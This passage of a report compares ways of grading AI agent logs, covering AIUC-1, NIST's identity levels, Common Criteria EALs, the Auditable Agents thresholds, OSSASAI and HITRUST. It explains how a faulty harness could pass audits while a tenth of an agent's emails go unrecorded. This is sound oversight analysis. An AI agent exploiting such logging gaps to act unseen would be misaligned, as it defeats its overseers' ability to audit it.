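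This is a form of reconciliation, and it works because training a large model uses an enormous amount of computing power. The nearest equivalent for the document agent would be the model provider's monthly bill, but one hidden email uses so little computing power that its cost would be too small to notice among thousands of other requests.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has written AIUC-1, a standard for agents themselves. In July 2026, AIUC sent the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, a *Response to Consultation* that reproduces the standard's requirements. AIUC-1 defines no levels, so an agent either gets the certificate or doesn't.

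Requirement E015 covers logging. It has core controls, which AIUC introduces as "shoulds", and supplemental ones, which it introduces as "mays".

| Control under E015 | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Activity records | Core | Inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata, for example |
| Storage | Core | Retention periods, access controls and removal of sensitive data |
| Full execution chains | Supplemental | Tool calls with their parameters and results, work passed to other agents, approvals, and reasoning where available |
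| Tamper evidence | Supplemental | Entries that nobody can change or delete, and a sequence in which gaps and reordering are detectable |

A separate requirement, D003, gives tracking all tool calls as an example of a core control but doesn't mention recording their parameters. A certified document agent's log could therefore omit an email's recipient and attachment, which would make policy P-7 impossible to check. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that financial institutions should keep records of tool calls with parameters and results, the permissions used, and human approvals. Its own standard leaves several of these records optional. AIUC also warned the Board that a model's account of its own reasoning is an unverified explanation.

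myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* reproduces an earlier version of E015, with the evidence that auditors typically take. For activity records, this is a screenshot of the logging code or settings, or some example log entries. For storage, it is a screenshot showing retention periods and access controls. Auditors repeat the check every 12 months. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, auditors must also review an agent's production code, configuration and logs.

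The faulty harness would probably pass. Its settings are correct, and any entries in a screenshot would come from the 90% it records. An auditor reading the code closely might find the fault, but the typical evidence for E015 doesn't include a comparison with another record.

AIUC-1 also requires technical tests at least every three months. They cover attacks on the agent, harmful or out-of-scope output, false statements, other risks that customers define, and unauthorised tool calls. None of them tests the log, but the testers know what they made the agent do, so in the tool-call tests they could look for each action in the log afterwards with almost no extra work. Schellman, another of the auditing firms, describes certification as involving thousands of adversarial scenarios. If 3,000 of these each led to a tool call and every call appeared in the log, the rule of three would put the miss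 rate for such calls below 0.1%.

A certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent. AIUC recommends that institutions reassess an agent sooner after a material change, including a change to its logging or monitoring. It also warns that a supplier's certificate doesn't show whether a customer has configured the product properly. If the law firm bought a certified agent and reduced its logging to save money, the supplier's certificate would remain valid.

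### Who earns money from the certificate

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and also sells insurance for agents. Schellman, Sensiba and BSI, a British standards and certification company, sell the audits of an agent's controls. Suppliers can use the certificate to promote their products. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 trustmark in its public registry of suppliers.

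In the US Common Criteria scheme, by comparison, private laboratories test products, but a government body oversees the laboratories and issues the certificates. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and acknowledges that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* has two authors who also work for AIUC and others who work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so some of the people calling for audits would also carry them out. These interests give a buyer reason to look at the tests as well as the certificate, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

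Insurance could make AIUC stricter, because an insurer that certifies careless companies may have to pay for their mistakes. How well this works depends on who bears the losses. It probably makes AIUC stricter about harmful actions than about logging, since a missing log entry rarely causes a loss directly and may make it harder for an injured client to prove a claim.

### One grade or several

The case for a single grade is mostly practical. A client choosing between 30 suppliers won't read 30 audit reports, but can reject everyone below level 2. A regulator can write the same condition into a rule, and a small firm without a security department can put it in a contract. The Cloud Security Alliance expects the trustmark to help companies judge a provider's agents. A single grade can also motivate suppliers to improve. If the weakest property determines the grade, they have to fix that property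 before they can advertise a higher grade.

The objection to a single grade is that somebody has to combine several properties into one number. If the grade is an average, strong signatures can make up for missing entries. If it is the lowest of the separate scores, as in the US government's new logging model, it doesn't overstate any property, but it doesn't show which one is weak. For example, one supplier might have a complete log that its staff can edit, and another might have a tamper-evident log that lacks a tenth of the emails. Both could be at level 1, but a client worried about dishonest staff should choose the second, while one worried about unnoticed leaks should choose the first.

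A grade can also encourage box-ticking. Once customers ask for level 2, suppliers have a reason to produce whatever evidence earns it, such as a screenshot of a logging setting. Brundage and colleagues want quality standards to prevent frontier auditing from becoming a "checkbox exercise". Publishing separate grades for four properties wouldn't remove the incentive, since suppliers could tick boxes for each one.

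Two US government schemes have already moved away from a single grade, for somewhat different reasons.

### Why NIST split its identity levels

Until 2017, NIST's guidelines on digital identity, SP 800-63, had one scale with four levels of assurance. It covered both how carefully an organisation checked who somebody was and how securely that person logged in afterwards. The third revision replaced it with three scales of three levels each:

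- **Identity Assurance Level:** how well the organisation has established who the person is.
- **Authenticator Assurance Level:** how securely the person logs in. It shares the abbreviation AAL with Brundage and colleagues' levels, by accident.
- **Federation Assurance Level:** how securely one organisation passes the result of a login to another.

In a bulletin, NIST (2017) said it separated the scales to fit better with how the market worked and to give organisations more flexibility. In a later FAQ, NIST (2022) added privacy as a reason. On the old scale, a service that wanted secure logins also had to collect proof of identity, even if it didn't need to know who its users were. With separate scales, it could require a strong login from anonymous users.

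The same answers show that the single scale concealed a weakness. Done properly, the old level 2 meant checking somebody's identity carefully and then protecting the account with only a password. An executive order prohibited this combination where personal information was involved. NIST therefore considered an organisation at level 2 to be either breaking the rules or insecure, and thought it had to do level 3 in order to do level 2 properly.

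Ubisecure, which sells identity software, gives an example of an employee with an identity level of 3, an authenticator level of 1 and a federation level of 2. The old scale would have given a single 1. That was a fair warning, but a reader could not have learned from it that the employer had already done the difficult part and only needed to replace the password with something stronger.

Separate grades may add less in practice than in theory. The 2017 text, in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Determining Levels of Assurance*, predicted that organisations would often choose the same level on all three scales. But ATARC's 2026 implementation guide for the fourth revision still treats identity and authenticator levels separately and has organisations tailor them to their needs.

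### Why the United States moved away from EALs

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the US Common Criteria scheme. In January 2009, an announcement on NIAP's website still used EALs to describe which foreign certificates the United States recognised. Later that year, NIAP began to replace EALs with protection profiles, which each set out the security requirements for one type of product.

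Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* blames the change on how suppliers defined the scope of evaluations. A supplier could submit a small part of its product, get a high EAL for that part and advertise the number without mentioning how little it covered. An agent supplier could do the same by submitting the log store but not the harness that writes to it.

Corsec's *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* emphasises the cost of an "arms race" over levels, which made evaluations slower and more expensive because laboratories had to review more evidence at each successive level. According to Black Box, which makes computer hardware, products with the same EAL could also have different functions, so buyers found them hard to compare. Black Box dates the end of EAL-based evaluations in the US scheme to 2013. All three companies sell security products or certification advice. Their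 accounts differ in emphasis, but each describes a number that conveyed less than buyers assumed.

A protection profile specifies both the functions and the tests. Under the international profile for network devices, for example, evaluators trigger each listed event and check that the device records it. A profile for agents could have evaluators send 300 emails of various sizes, some simultaneously, and check that each one appears in the log. The result would be more useful to a law firm than an EAL, but each type of agent would need its own profile, revised as agents changed.

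EALs still exist alongside the profiles. NIAP slides list 52 profiles and 81 product evaluations in the 2024 fiscal year, and the 2022 edition of the international standard (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines the EALs. Corsec's *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions* explains that countries in the scheme recognise each other's certificates up to roughly EAL4 if the product follows a jointly developed profile, and roughly EAL2 otherwise. Keyfactor's *Common Criteria Evaluation* reports that having both kinds of evaluation confuses the market. Some profiles specify a package whose label begins with "EAL 1", which buyers can mistake for a poor grade even though it is what the profile requires.

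NIST's change supports grading the properties of an agent log separately. The US experience with EALs shows that separate grades aren't enough if the supplier can choose which part of the system they cover.

### A threshold for each property

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues define seven measures and call a run of an agent auditable only if it meets a threshold on every one. Whoever deploys the agent sets the thresholds to suit its use. The measures are based on the five things an auditor needs to establish: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. The paper avoids an overall score because a log can do well on four of these and fail on the fifth.

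The table applies this to the four March emails with attachments, using thresholds that a cautious client might choose. The firm supplies its agent log and grant log, and the client uses the gateway log to count what is missing. For simplicity, the example assumes that the agent did send the fourth email.

| Measure | What it measures | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | Share of relevant actions with an entry | 100% | 75% | No |
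| Record fidelity | Share of needed fields in the entries that exist | 95% | 92% | No |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases, such as approval and sending, in the record | 90% | 63% to 83% | No |
| Gap burden | Amount missing, counted here in phases | 0 | 1 to 3 | No |
| Policy decidability | Share of policies with a clear verdict | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Attribution completeness | Share of actions that the record traces fully to those responsible | 90% | 25% or 50% | No |
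| Integrity Strength | Protection against changes, from 0 to 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

Fidelity is below 100% because the entry for tx-31 has only three of the four fields the client needs. It lacks a reference to a grant or confirmation. The two logs show five phases: approval and sending for tx-19 and tx-23, and sending for tx-31. The actual number is between six and eight, because nobody knows whether a person approved tx-31 or confirmed the fourth email in the chat window. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Attribution depends on whether the client accepts the confirmation of tx-23, for which the harness is the only source of evidence.

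To turn these results into a single grade, the client could count the Integrity Strength score as 100%, leave out gap burden, which isn't a percentage, and average the rest. The agent would score between 76% and 83%, which sounds respectable even though the log lacks one email in four. Using the weakest result instead gives 25% or 50%, which is a useful warning but doesn't show that the log is well protected against outsiders. The seven separate results show that the firm should first find out why the fourth email is missing and stop accepting confirmations in the chat window.

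Separate thresholds also stop a supplier from raising its fidelity by recording less, because its coverage would then fall.

The method still produces a single yes or no, which depends on who sets the thresholds. If the firm set coverage at 70%, attribution at 25% and the others just as generously, the same log would count as auditable. EALs had a similar problem because suppliers could define what evaluators examined. A client therefore needs to see the thresholds and the results as well as the verdict.

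The perfect score for policy decidability is also misleading. The measure counts policies, and tx-23 alone is enough to establish that the firm broke P-7, so the firm scores 100% even though two of the four emails still have no verdict. Detection time has no threshold because Nian and colleagues treat it as a measure of audit quality, not of whether an audit is possible, so a firm that noticed tx-23 after six months could pass.

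The thresholds grade the quality of the log, not the strength of the evidence about it. The 75% for coverage is credible because the client counted the emails in a record that the agent's team doesn't control. The firm would have reported 100% if it had used its own agent log. So the same figure can deserve very different levels of confidence, depending on who measured it and against what.

### Schemes that come close to grading agent logs

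OSSASAI, an open security standard for agent systems, has three levels, with stricter logging requirements and more independent assessment at each step up. Level 1 requires only basic logging and a self-assessment. Level 2 requires comprehensive logging with retention rules and recommends an outside assessment. Level 3 requires tamper-evident logging, an independent assessment and an annual penetration test. An agent that handles regulated personal data must meet level 3, so the law firm's agent would probably have to.

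The levels grade the security of the whole system, so even level 3 doesn't indicate how much confidence the log deserves. None of the listed controls compares the log with a second record, so the faulty harness could meet the logging requirement by protecting its 360 entries.

OSSASAI is also at an early stage. The document is version 0.2.0, and its summary gives 19 mandatory controls at level 2 and 23 at level 3, but its lists contain 17 and 21. It matches its top level with the highest levels of a maturity model, NIST's strictest impact category and EAL5 to EAL6. This puts an organisation's practice, a system's requirements and the depth of an evaluation on one scale, although a supplier can be strong in one and weak in the others.

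HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security programmes, has drafted a requirement for AI system logs. The logs must include details such as the exact output and the model version. Assessors give this single requirement maturity scores for how far the organisation has a policy on it, measures whether its controls work and deals with the problems it finds. The draft requires organisations to confirm through reviews, tests or audits that they retain, protect and sanitise their logs as their policy requires. An organisation could do all three without checking whether any entries are missing.
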